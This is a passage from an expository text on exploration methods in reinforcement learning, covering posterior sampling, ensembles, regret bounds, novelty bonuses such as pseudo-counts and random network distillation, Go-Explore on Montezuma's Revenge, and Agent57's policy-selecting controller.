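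UCRL2 makes better use of partial knowledge. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the upper confidence bounds of the bandit problem to worlds with many states. The agent puts a margin of error around each estimated reward and each set of transition probabilities (the chances of landing in each next state). It finds the world with the highest achievable average reward among all those that fit within these margins, and follows the best policy for that world. It keeps this policy until it has doubled its number of tries of some action in some state, and then recalculates. Over T steps its regret grows roughly as √T, whereas the guarantee for R-max translates into T^(2/3) at best. At a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, leaving out the other factors in the bounds.

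One of those other factors is the diameter D, the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. Recovering from a mistake can take up to D steps on average. If the agent can fall into a trap, a situation it cannot recover from, D is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

### One imagined world per episode

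Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies Thompson sampling to whole worlds. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved the first regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds. Before each episode, it updates this distribution with what it has observed, draws one world at random from it and computes the best policy for that world. It then follows that policy for the whole episode.

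In a version of Deep Sea with more uncertainty, a chest at the end of the route contains either treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1, with equal probability. Suppose the agent already knows what every button does and is unsure only about the chest. In half of the agent's draws, the chest holds treasure. After such a draw, the agent goes right all the way and learns what the chest actually contains. This takes two episodes on average.

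Now suppose the agent draws a new world at every step. At each cell on the route, it has a 50% chance of drawing a bomb and moving left, which puts the chest out of reach for that episode. It reaches the chest only if it draws treasure N times in a row, which has probability 2^−N. At N = 20, redrawing at every step raises the expected wait from two episodes to about a million, even though the agent's beliefs and its rule for choosing actions are the same. Russo and colleagues found this in simulations of a chain of states with a reward at one end or the other. When the prior matched the chain, an agent that drew once per episode always learned which end held the reward in a single episode. With a vaguer prior, redrawing at every step did less badly but was still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap widened as the chain grew.

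The draw acts like a higher-level decision. It determines which guess the agent tests for the whole episode, and the action-choosing part then simply exploits that guess.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues derived formulas for the learning times on the grid with the uncertain chest, for an agent that knows the layout but not what the buttons do. The last column shows the values these formulas give for N = 20.

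| How the agent explores | Episodes to learn the best policy | At N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only for immediate information | probably never | – |
| Random noise at each step | grows as 2^N | about a million |
| Optimism | at most N | 20 |
| One sampled world per episode | at most about 2N on average | 40 |

Optimism wins here because the sampling agent spends half its episodes avoiding the supposed bomb. In larger problems, posterior sampling usually does better. UCRL2 allows every estimate to be wrong in the favourable direction at once. If a route has 20 independent uncertainties of one unit each, full optimism adds 20 units to its value, while the total in a sampled world typically deviates by √20, or about 4.5. The optimistic agent therefore keeps returning to routes that are very unlikely to be good. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*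 (2016) reports simulations in which posterior sampling did far better than UCRL2. Posterior sampling is also simpler to compute, since the agent solves one world at a time instead of searching through a whole set.

Neither method takes an action just to gain information. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with many options, where only one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An extra action gives at most half that reward, but the size of its reward reveals which option is the good one. Posterior sampling never takes this action, because it is never the best one, whichever option is good. With 1,000 options, posterior sampling tries about 500 on average before it finds the good one, whereas taking the extra action once would identify it.

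### Ensembles of neural networks

Drawing a whole world requires a list of states and a model of how they connect, which an agent playing from screen images doesn't have. A common alternative is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action directly from the image. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

reward + γ × highest estimated value in the next state.

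DQN normally explores by epsilon-greedy. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) replaced this with an approximation of posterior sampling. The network has several outputs, called heads, that share the lower layers. Each head starts from different random weights and learns from its own random selection of the agent's experience, so their estimates differ where data are scarce. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends.

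A head can lead the agent toward a distant reward without having learned the whole route. Suppose the agent has reached column 12 of Deep Sea but has never moved right from there, and one head happens to give that move a value of 0.3. Because each update includes the best value in the next state, training carries this estimate back to column 11, then column 10, and eventually to the start. When the agent next follows that head, it goes straight to column 12 and tries the move. On a chain of states similar to Deep Sea, this method worked at lengths where DQN failed. Two variants also failed, one that picked a new head at every step and one that combined all the heads into a single policy.

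Across 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, though its best scores were roughly the same. Many of these games give small rewards along the right route, so exploring with random noise works fairly well. Bootstrapped DQN performed equally well however much experience its heads shared, so the authors trained every head on all the experience. The useful disagreement between heads on Atari must then have come mostly from their random starting weights, which raises a doubt about the method.

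Starting weights are a fragile source of disagreement. If the agent has never seen a reward, every head can learn to predict zero everywhere, and then no head gives it a reason to go anywhere new. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a second random network to each head, which training never changes:

value from head k = trained network k + fixed random network k.

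Training adjusts only the first part, so that the sum fits the data. If the fixed network outputs 0.3 for a move that turns out to be worth nothing, the trained network learns to output −0.3. Nothing forces this correction for moves the agent has never tried, so the heads keep disagreeing about them. A closely related procedure provably produces exact samples from the posterior distribution for linear models with Gaussian noise, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

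With 20 heads, this version solved Deep Sea grids up to N = 60. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling N made learning take about eight times as long. Ensembles without the fixed networks beat epsilon-greedy but stalled on larger grids. Because a method that lists the cells could also solve Deep Sea, the authors tried a task with continuous states, in which a cart must swing a pole upright. Moving the cart cost 0.1, and only a balanced, centred pole earned a reward. The agent with fixed random networks learned the task, but none of the others tested earned a positive reward.

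The bsuite test runs grids from N = 10 to N = 50 for 10,000 episodes each, so random pressing has a reasonable chance of reaching the reward only up to about N = 13. Of the three agents that Osband, Doron and colleagues compared, only bootstrapped DQN coped with large grids. This result is less impressive because Osband helped develop both the test and the method. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) found that bootstrapped DQN performed much worse on a version of Deep Sea with random outcomes.

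### A regret bound and its limits

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled how well plain posterior sampling does in finite problems. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as learning goes on, its expected regret is at most

√(S × A × H³ × K).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. No algorithm can achieve slower growth on the hardest problems. The 2013 bound had S in place of √S, so with 10,000 states the new bound is 100 times smaller. Other bounds proved after 2013 had already closed part of this gap, but only with extra assumptions about the prior.

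On Deep Sea, the step number fixes the row, so S is N, the number of columns, A is 2 and H is N. The bound becomes N²√(2K). An agent that never finds the reward loses about 1 per episode, or K in total, so the bound starts to rule out this failure when K exceeds 2N⁴. That threshold is 320,000 episodes at N = 20 and about 5 million at N = 40, while the wait under random pressing rises from about one million episodes to one trillion. The omitted constants and logarithms make the real thresholds much higher, but the wait under random pressing still grows much faster with N.

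The theorem averages over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, so it gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior is badly wrong. It also assumes that the agent can sample and plan exactly. The greater problem is that S, the number of states, can be enormous. A ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible forms, and with that many states the bound is not useful until K is at least as large. An agent with a camera may never see the same image twice, so it has to generalise from one state to another. Researchers call this function approximation, because a formula or network with adjustable parameters replaces the table of separate values.

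In recent theory, regret bounds depend on how complicated that formula is rather than on the number of states. Goo and Hong also cover worlds whose transition probabilities are a mixture of known patterns with d unknown weights. If the agent knows the rewards, the regret of posterior sampling is at most about d√(H³K), however many states there are. For optimistic methods with linear formulas, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) improves the bounds that apply when the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. Regret can then grow as a power of log K, much more slowly than √K. These results require someone to supply the right patterns or features beforehand.

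Some large problems need no deliberate exploration. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies cases where the unknown part of the world changes independently of the agent's actions, as customer demand might for a small shop. The agent sees that part whatever it does, and the paper gives an upper bound on the agent's regret that grows only as √K. In Deep Sea, by contrast, the agent must reach the end of the route to see what is there.

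For more general formulas, theorists use the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which a learner whose guesses fit all the earlier ones can still be wrong about the next. It equals the number of entries in a table, or about the number of weights in a linear formula. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses a version of it to measure how hard a problem is to explore, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses another for agents that must work in a world slightly different from the one they trained in. But even simple neural networks can have an eluder dimension that grows exponentially with the size of the input, which makes the bounds as uninformative as those that count states. Agents built on large networks therefore still explore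 by rules of thumb, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes, and researchers have to judge those rules mainly by experiment.

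## Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding an agent for novelty

Researchers have tested many such rules of thumb on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps. Each of its three levels is a pyramid of 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and carry it back to one of two locked doors. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, called it perhaps the hardest game in the standard Atari test collection.

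The agent earns no points on the way to the key, and it loses lives when it makes mistakes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. They estimate that an agent acting randomly finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. An average human player scores 4,753 points.

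DQN, the network that became known in 2015 for learning dozens of Atari games from the screen, averaged only 0.02 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames in the comparison by Bellemare and colleagues. An agent usually acts once every four frames, so this is about 50 million steps, in which random play would find the key roughly a hundred times. The first reward was therefore reachable, but probably too rare for the network to learn from.

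### A bonus for rare visits

One remedy is intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself, usually for novelty, on top of the reward from the task. In a small world, the agent can count its visits to each state and add

bonus = β / √N

to the reward, where N is the count and β sets how much novelty is worth. The square root has the same origin as the margin in UCB1. The error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus falls at the rate at which the agent's uncertainty does.

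UCB1 adds its margin only when it compares the currently available options. A novelty bonus is part of the reward, so it also raises the value estimates of the states that lead to it. In Deep Sea, a bonus of 0.1 in an unvisited cell near the bottom would pass back to the starting cell largely intact and outweigh the penalties for moving right, which total only 0.01. This produces deep exploration without an ensemble or a sampled world. The level that picks the actions still handles exploration. Its policy maximises a single sum that includes the novelty bonus, and a programmer sets the bonus's weight beforehand.

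A bonus that falls as 1/N shrinks so fast that it can drop below the agent's remaining error before the agent has tested a state properly. After 10,000 visits, it is a hundred times smaller than a bonus that falls as 1/√N. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved that no algorithm with a 1/N bonus can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. When Bellemare and colleagues compared the two bonuses on 60 Atari games, the 1/√N bonus performed better after 200 million frames.

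### Counting screens that never repeat

Exact counts are useless on images, because hardly any screen appears twice. If the creature stands one pixel further left, the screen is new and N is zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count derived from a density model, which estimates how probable each image is given the images so far.

Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same screen after training on it once more. If the model simply counted, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens so far. Solving these two equations for N gives

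N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose ρ is 0.01. If seeing the screen once more raises ρ to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. If ρ rises only to 0.0102, the pseudo-count is about 50. Real screens have far smaller probabilities, but the formula works the same way. The more familiar a screen is, the less seeing it again changes the model. Because the model generalises between similar images, a slightly altered view of a familiar room also gets a high count.

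The density model in these experiments worked on screens reduced to 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades of grey, and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. The researchers checked the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. During the test, the chicken was at its starting position about 140,000 times and reached the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, but they began near zero, grew in step with the real counts and were higher for the more frequent event.

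In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus saw 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, while the same agent without it saw two. The agent with the bonus scored an average of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

This result also depended on a change to how the network learned. The researchers mixed the rewards the agent went on to collect into the network's usual step-by-step estimates. Without that change, the agent still explored more than its rival, but its performance soon collapsed. With the bonus and a different learner, the one from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent averaged only 143 points after 200 million frames. The average rose to 1,127 when losing a life no longer counted as the end of an episode. An agent that treats each death as the end of the episode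 gives no value to what it might discover in its next life.

The theory behind pseudo-counts also requires the density model to learn more slowly over time, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). For example, the thousandth observation added to an average moves it by about a thousandth of the distance between the two. A model that adjusts faster than this changes too much on familiar screens, so ρ′ − ρ is too large, the count is too small, and the agent keeps getting a bonus for places it knows well.

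### Copying a random network

Burda and colleagues did without the density model. Their method, random network distillation (RND), has three parts:

1. A target network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. Training never changes it.
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the screens that the agent visits.
3. The bonus for a screen is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

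The target's outputs are arbitrary, but a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples, so the difference between the predictor's output and the target's is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. To test this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit the training set contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit. If a predictor matched the target perfectly on every possible image, the bonus would be zero everywhere, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

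RND is closely related to the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues added to their ensembles. When such an ensemble is trained to predict zero everywhere, the trained networks learn to cancel the output of the fixed random ones, and whatever output remains plays the same role as the predictor's error in RND.

The agent's estimate of future points stops at "game over", but its estimate of future novelty continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues compare this to a player attempting a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. A player who fails loses little beyond the time spent replaying the familiar part. If future novelty dropped to zero at the end of a game, the agent would avoid such risks. If the estimate of future points also continued into the next game, the agent could exploit this by collecting an early reward, losing on purpose and starting again.

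An agent trained only on the novelty bonus, without the score, found more than half of the rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. When the score was included, the average score reached 8,152 after almost two billion frames, compared with 2,497 for PPO, the same learning algorithm without a bonus. The best run in all the experiments scored 17,500, visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once.

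Once the agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. RND rewards rare experiences, whether or not they are useful. Dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which may be why they kept earning a bonus.

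The agent also rarely solved the puzzle at the end of the level. There are six doors and four keys, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them. This means leaving easier doors shut, although opening them gives an immediate reward. The bonus was too small to make up for giving up that reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

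*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that RND needs well-chosen starting weights for the random network, and that its bonus fades as the predictor learns to generalise. The bonus can also be inconsistent. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct this by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution. How the bonus will shrink can then be calculated by assuming that the outputs for different screens are independent, which may not be true of similar screens.

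### The noisy television

A common earlier bonus was the agent's error in predicting the next screen from the current screen and action. Suppose a maze contains a television showing static. The next frame of static is unpredictable, so the error never shrinks, and an agent with this bonus may stay in front of the television indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because the bonus rewards prediction error caused by randomness as well as by lack of experience, and more visits reduce only the error caused by lack of experience.

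Burda and colleagues found a real case in Montezuma's Revenge. Atari tests commonly use "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so that memorising a fixed sequence does not work. An agent with the next-screen bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the border, it could never predict whether one more step would take it across, so it kept earning the bonus. Its final average score was 400 points.

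RND avoids this trap because the predictor only has to match the target's output for the current screen, which is fixed for any given screen. Once both rooms are familiar, the agent gets almost no bonus for crossing between them. The television could still cause trouble because each frame of static is a new image, so the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalise from old static to new.

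Pseudo-counts do not involve predicting the next screen either, but they can gradually develop the same problem. For example, suppose a density model treats each of the 1,764 pixels separately and has learned that all eight shades are equally likely. After a million frames of static, it gives the next frame a pseudo-count of only about 80. A still picture would have a count of a million, so the static keeps a bonus about a hundred times larger. Another approach rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, since an agent can't get better at predicting static. But this takes a lot of computation and is hard to use with large networks.

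### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, blamed the remaining failures on two other problems, which they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment means the agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose it explores part of the left side of the pyramid, then finds something new on the right and spends a long time there. The network may forget how to reach the unexplored part on the left. The agent has already used up the bonus along that route, so no bonus leads it back.

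Derailment means the agent remembers the place but fails to get there because it explores on the way. If the route takes 100 correct actions and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it completes the route without a random action on only 0.6% of attempts. Cutting the rate of random actions to 0.1% raises that figure to 90%, but then the agent hardly explores when it arrives.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached, together with the best known route to each, and repeats four steps:

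1. Choose a place from the archive, with better odds for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

Go-Explore decides what counts as a new place by shrinking each screen to a small grey picture and grouping screens that look the same at that size into one "cell". It adjusts the size and the number of shades as it goes, because too many cells would overfill the archive and too few would hide real discoveries. Shrinking also averages fine static into an even grey, although larger random changes on the screen could still fill the archive with worthless cells. In the preprint of the same paper, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe the Atari exploration step as 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one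 so that the explorer keeps moving in one direction.

Go-Explore still uses counts to choose a cell. *TopoExplore* (2026), which builds on the method, lists how often Go-Explore has chosen a cell, how often it has seen the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since the cell last led to something new. These counts are not part of the reward. A higher-level controller uses them to decide where exploration starts, and it prevents exploration on the way there and forces it on arrival.

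This first phase produces a fixed series of button presses, which may fail if anything in the game happens differently. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which trains a neural network using the best routes as demonstrations, in a version of the game with sticky actions.

| Agent | Average score | Reloads saved game states? | Uses hand-picked information about the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | no | no |
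| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 | no | no |
| PPO | 2,497 | no | no |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | no | no |
| Go-Explore, cells from the screen image | 43,791 | yes | no |
| Go-Explore, cells from position, room, level and keys | 1,731,645 | yes | yes |
| Go-Explore, returning by a trained policy | 97,728 | no | yes |

The highest score in the table beats the human world record of 1.2 million, even with the usual limit of 400,000 frames per game. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

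The scores do not isolate the effect of each method, because the later agents also trained for much longer. The pseudo-count agent trained for 100 million frames, RND for about two billion and Go-Explore for about 30 billion. Longer training cannot explain the whole gap, since Ecoffet and colleagues point out that many older algorithms had stopped improving. The hand-picked information does not explain the gap by itself either, because a count-based agent with the same information scored 12,240.

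### What if the agent cannot reload the game?

Go-Explore's best results depend on an emulator's ability to save the complete state of a game and reload it instantly, which returns the agent to exactly that state without taking any steps in the game. If the game is fully deterministic, the agent can instead restart and replay its stored actions, as *TopoExplore* also describes, but this takes extra steps. Neither method works for a robot on a slippery floor, and a doctor cannot return a patient to last week's condition to try another drug.

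Ecoffet and colleagues therefore also trained a policy to travel to a chosen cell through intermediate goals along the best known route. This version explored with sticky actions switched on and never reloaded a state. It scored 97,728 points, eight times the score of the count-based agent with the same information, so returning first helps even without reloading. This was only about an eighteenth of what Go-Explore scored with reloading, although the policy-based agent was still improving when its training ended. When the agent also used the trained policy for the exploration step, it eventually discovered more than four times as many cells as it did with random actions, because it had to learn only once how to get past a given type of obstacle.

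A task with a simulated robot arm tested the diagnosis more directly. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and got a reward only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A count-based agent with the same cells as Go-Explore also found none, despite having 100 times the experience that Go-Explore's exploration phase needed. The count-based agent received a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The researchers attribute this to derailment, because a few random movements can spoil a grip. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

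Returning to an earlier point is easy in text, because a program can keep the beginning of an answer and rewrite the rest. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) uses this to train language models, restarting answers from the points where the model's predictions were most uncertain.

### Do the bonuses help in other games?

A method developed on one famous game may suit only that game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested this by giving the same learner, a strong descendant of DQN called Rainbow, several different bonuses. The recent bonuses did not significantly improve scores on Montezuma's Revenge or on the seven games known for hard exploration. On easier games, the bonuses sometimes lowered the score, even below that of epsilon-greedy.

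The earlier papers contain signs of the same problem. In the main comparison of 60 games by Bellemare and colleagues, the learner from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* had the best score on 26 games without the bonus and on 24 with it. The bonus helped in some games where the plain learner scored 0, raising the average to 27 in Freeway and to 749 in Enduro, a racing game. But in Up and Down, it lowered the average from about 34,000 to 9,000. RND likewise raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,859, but it made almost no difference in Solaris and found no positive reward in Pitfall.

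A novelty bonus changes the agent's objective. If ordinary play already finds rewards, time spent on rare screens is mostly wasted, and the agent must also learn values that change as the bonus fades. The results of Ali Taïga and colleagues also suggest that some of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from the learning algorithms and the amount of training rather than from the bonuses.

### More training instead of a bonus

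Without any novelty bonus, PPO averaged about 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which DQN had scored nothing. PPO trained for two billion frames, or about 500 million steps, which is enough for random play to find the key around a thousand times and leave the first room about a hundred times. More experience can therefore replace some deliberate exploration, as long as random actions occasionally reach a reward. It helps much less when they very rarely do, as on a large Deep Sea grid.

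Craftax, a survival game from 2024, runs entirely on graphics processors, which makes very long training practical. The full version has 43 actions and nine floors, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), and the maximum return is 226. A plain PPO agent in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) reached 41.5, or 18% of the maximum. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trained several agents for a billion steps each. RND did worse without an entropy bonus, and a new method with neither an entropy bonus nor a novelty bonus was competitive with PPO and RND agents that used bonuses.

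An unconfirmed figure from Cornelisse (September 2026) is much higher, at 71% of the maximum after 20 billion steps of standard PPO. Standard PPO has no novelty bonus, but it often includes an entropy bonus, as the PPO settings in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* do, and whether this agent had one is unconfirmed. If the figure is right, long training in Craftax can achieve much of what researchers hoped to get from novelty bonuses. The agent would still be exploring, because PPO chooses its actions at random from its policy, and over 20 billion steps it would often succeed by chance. Craftax also rewards many small achievements, so the agent needs only a short run of lucky actions to reach the next reward. Montezuma's Revenge offers far fewer such intermediate rewards, and the robot arm's task offered none.

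Even very long training leaves some tasks unreliable. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO in Craftax-Classic, a simpler, one-floor version of Craftax. After 10 billion steps, the agent earned almost every achievement in each episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of them. It had clearly discovered diamonds by then, so its problem was collecting them consistently, which a reward for novelty would not obviously fix.

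An agent's score can also plateau for reasons other than too little exploration. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO*, an earlier version of the agents in the simulated world Kinetix stalled at five billion steps. Agents kept improving well beyond that point after the researchers ran more copies of the environment in parallel and adjusted the other settings to match. A novelty bonus can also work better at larger scale. In one experiment by Burda and colleagues, RND's average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 7,570 to 10,070 when they increased the number of parallel copies from 32 to 1,024 and used about ten times as many frames.

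Outside a simulator, this much experience is rarely available. A robot taking ten actions per second would need about 63 years to complete 20 billion steps.

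## Agent57: a second learner that sets how much to explore

A novelty bonus can raise the score in one Atari game and lower it in another, so no single weight for the bonus suits every game. DeepMind's Agent57 uses a second learner, above the policy, to set the weight. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented Agent57 as the first program to beat an average human player's score on all 57 games in the standard test collection.

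### One setting for 57 games

Earlier programs beat the human score on most of the games, but each failed on different ones. R2D2, a descendant of DQN that has a memory and learns from many copies of a game at once, beat it on 52. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, beat it on 51. MuZero reached about 275 times the human level in Beam Rider but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Never Give Up, an agent with a strong novelty bonus, also beat the human score on 51. It did well in Montezuma's Revenge, but it was hardly better than random play in Surround, where each player tries to trap the other.

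In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with many weights on novelty at once, so they could compare a policy that ignores novelty with one that explores strongly, both from the same network.

| Game | Score with novelty weight 0 | Score with novelty weight 0.3 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 16,800 | 4,753 |
| Zaxxon | 111,100 | 190,100 | 9,173 |
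| Pitfall | 7,800 | 1,300 | 6,464 |
| Pong | 19.6 | −9.7 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 99.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| Surround | −9.6 | −7.3 | 6.5 |

These are averages over three runs, and the runs differed widely in Montezuma's Revenge, but the gaps in Pong and Boxing are too large to be chance. Changing the maximum weight for all games doesn't help much either. In Pitfall, the agent scored 3,300 with a maximum of 0.2, 8,400 with 0.3 and 1,300 with 0.5. In Solaris, it scored higher with 0.2 than with 0.3.

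The discount factor γ, which sets how much distant rewards count, causes a similar conflict. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate, but the penalty arrives only at the end of the run. A penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its size when γ = 0.997 and 90% when γ = 0.9999. The higher value brought R2D2 close to the human score in Skiing but made learning very unstable across the full set of games.

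The best setting also changes during training. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) varied how random, how optimistic and how repetitive an agent's actions were in 15 Atari games. No setting was best in every game. The setting that led after the first tenth of training often finished with a much lower score than the best one, so a short early trial is not a reliable way to choose.

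### Two kinds of novelty, 32 policies

Never Give Up calculates its novelty bonus by multiplying two numbers:

bonus = (1/√n) × M.

Here n measures how often the agent has been in a similar situation during the current episode. The agent keeps a memory of the episode so far and finds the ten entries most like its current situation. Each entry adds between almost 0 (for a very different situation) and 1 (for an identical one) to n. With four identical entries, the bonus is half as large as with one. The agent clears the memory at the start of each episode.

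M measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It comes from random network distillation, in which a network's prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens. M is 1 when the error is at or below its running average, 3 when the error is two standard deviations above it, and at most 5. Without this factor, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 10,400 to 3,000.

Because M never drops below 1, a room that the agent has seen a thousand times still earns a bonus on the first visit of each episode. The agent is therefore still rewarded for travelling through familiar rooms to reach unexplored ones, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus disappears once the route is familiar.

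The memory stores a summary of each screen instead of the raw screen. The summary comes from a separate network that learns to predict which action the agent took between one screen and the next. Anything the agent cannot influence doesn't help with this prediction, so the summary tends to leave it out. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues tested this in mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Their agent learned to follow each corridor to its end before turning back. With a summary from an untrained network, or with random network distillation alone, the agent only learned to avoid the walls. It could earn novelty rewards by moving back and forth between two squares while the colours changed.

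A bonus that never fades creates a new problem, because a policy that pursues it never stops exploring. Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies in one network, which receives the policy's number as an extra input. Policy j maximises

game reward + β(j) × novelty bonus,

with β(j) rising from 0 to 0.3. Most of the weights lie near the two ends: eleven are below 0.011 and twelve are above 0.289. The discount factor falls from 0.997 for the policy that ignores novelty to 0.99 for the most exploratory one. Novelty arrives at almost every step, so a policy that seeks it has less need to look far ahead.

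All 32 policies share what the network learns about the game, and the researchers report the score of the policy with β = 0. A version with a single exploring policy lost at Pong with a score of −9.4, while the version with 32 policies scored 19.6. But Never Give Up gives every policy an equal share of the playing time, even in a game where most of them are useless.

### A bandit above the policies

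Agent57 replaces the equal shares with a higher-level controller. It has 256 actors, which are copies of the agent playing separate copies of the game, and each actor has its own controller. The controller treats the 32 policies as the options of a bandit problem:

1. Before an episode, it picks one policy.
2. The actor follows that policy until the episode ends, apart from some random actions.
3. The controller records the game score, without discounting and without the novelty bonus.
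4. The episode goes into a shared store, from which a single network learns.

Half the time, the controller picks a policy at random. Otherwise, it takes the policy with the highest value of

average score in the window + √(1/n),

where n is the number of times it has picked the policy within the window. This is a simplified sliding-window UCB, which forgets old results because the policies keep changing. The window covers the last 160 episodes according to the paper's text, although its table of settings gives 90.

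In a window of 160 episodes, the half chosen at random includes only two or three tries of each policy. In high-scoring games, the margin √(1/n) adds little further exploration. Suppose one policy averages 2,500 points over 60 episodes and another averages 2,400 over two. If the formula uses unscaled scores, as written in the paper, the margins are 0.13 and 0.71 points, too small to close the 100-point gap. The random picks must then do nearly all of the controller's exploring.

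Badia, Piot and colleagues gave each actor its own controller because the actors act at random at different rates, from 40% of steps down to about 0.03%, and a policy that works well with few random actions may fail with many.

A separate evaluator measures how well the agent plays, and its games don't enter the training data. It has its own controller, which makes only 1% of its picks at random and uses a window of 3,600 episodes. This long window gives steadier averages than the actors' short one but follows changes more slowly. The evaluator alternates between five episodes that train its controller and five that use the policy with the best average. Only the second group counts towards the reported score.

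The evaluator's choices differed between games. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor. In H.E.R.O., it generally chose a high novelty weight throughout training. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones with lower novelty weights and higher discount factors.

### Separate estimates for score and novelty

Never Give Up's single network had to predict game reward and novelty together, and this sometimes failed even in simple tasks. Agent57 uses two networks:

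value of an action = task value + β(j) × novelty value.

One network learns from the game reward and the other from the novelty bonus. Each estimates how much of its own reward the agent will collect by following the policy that maximises the sum of the two. Splitting the estimate this way lets each network adjust to the size and noisiness of its own reward. The split would make no difference with exact tables instead of neural networks, because the two estimates would add up to the same total as a single table.

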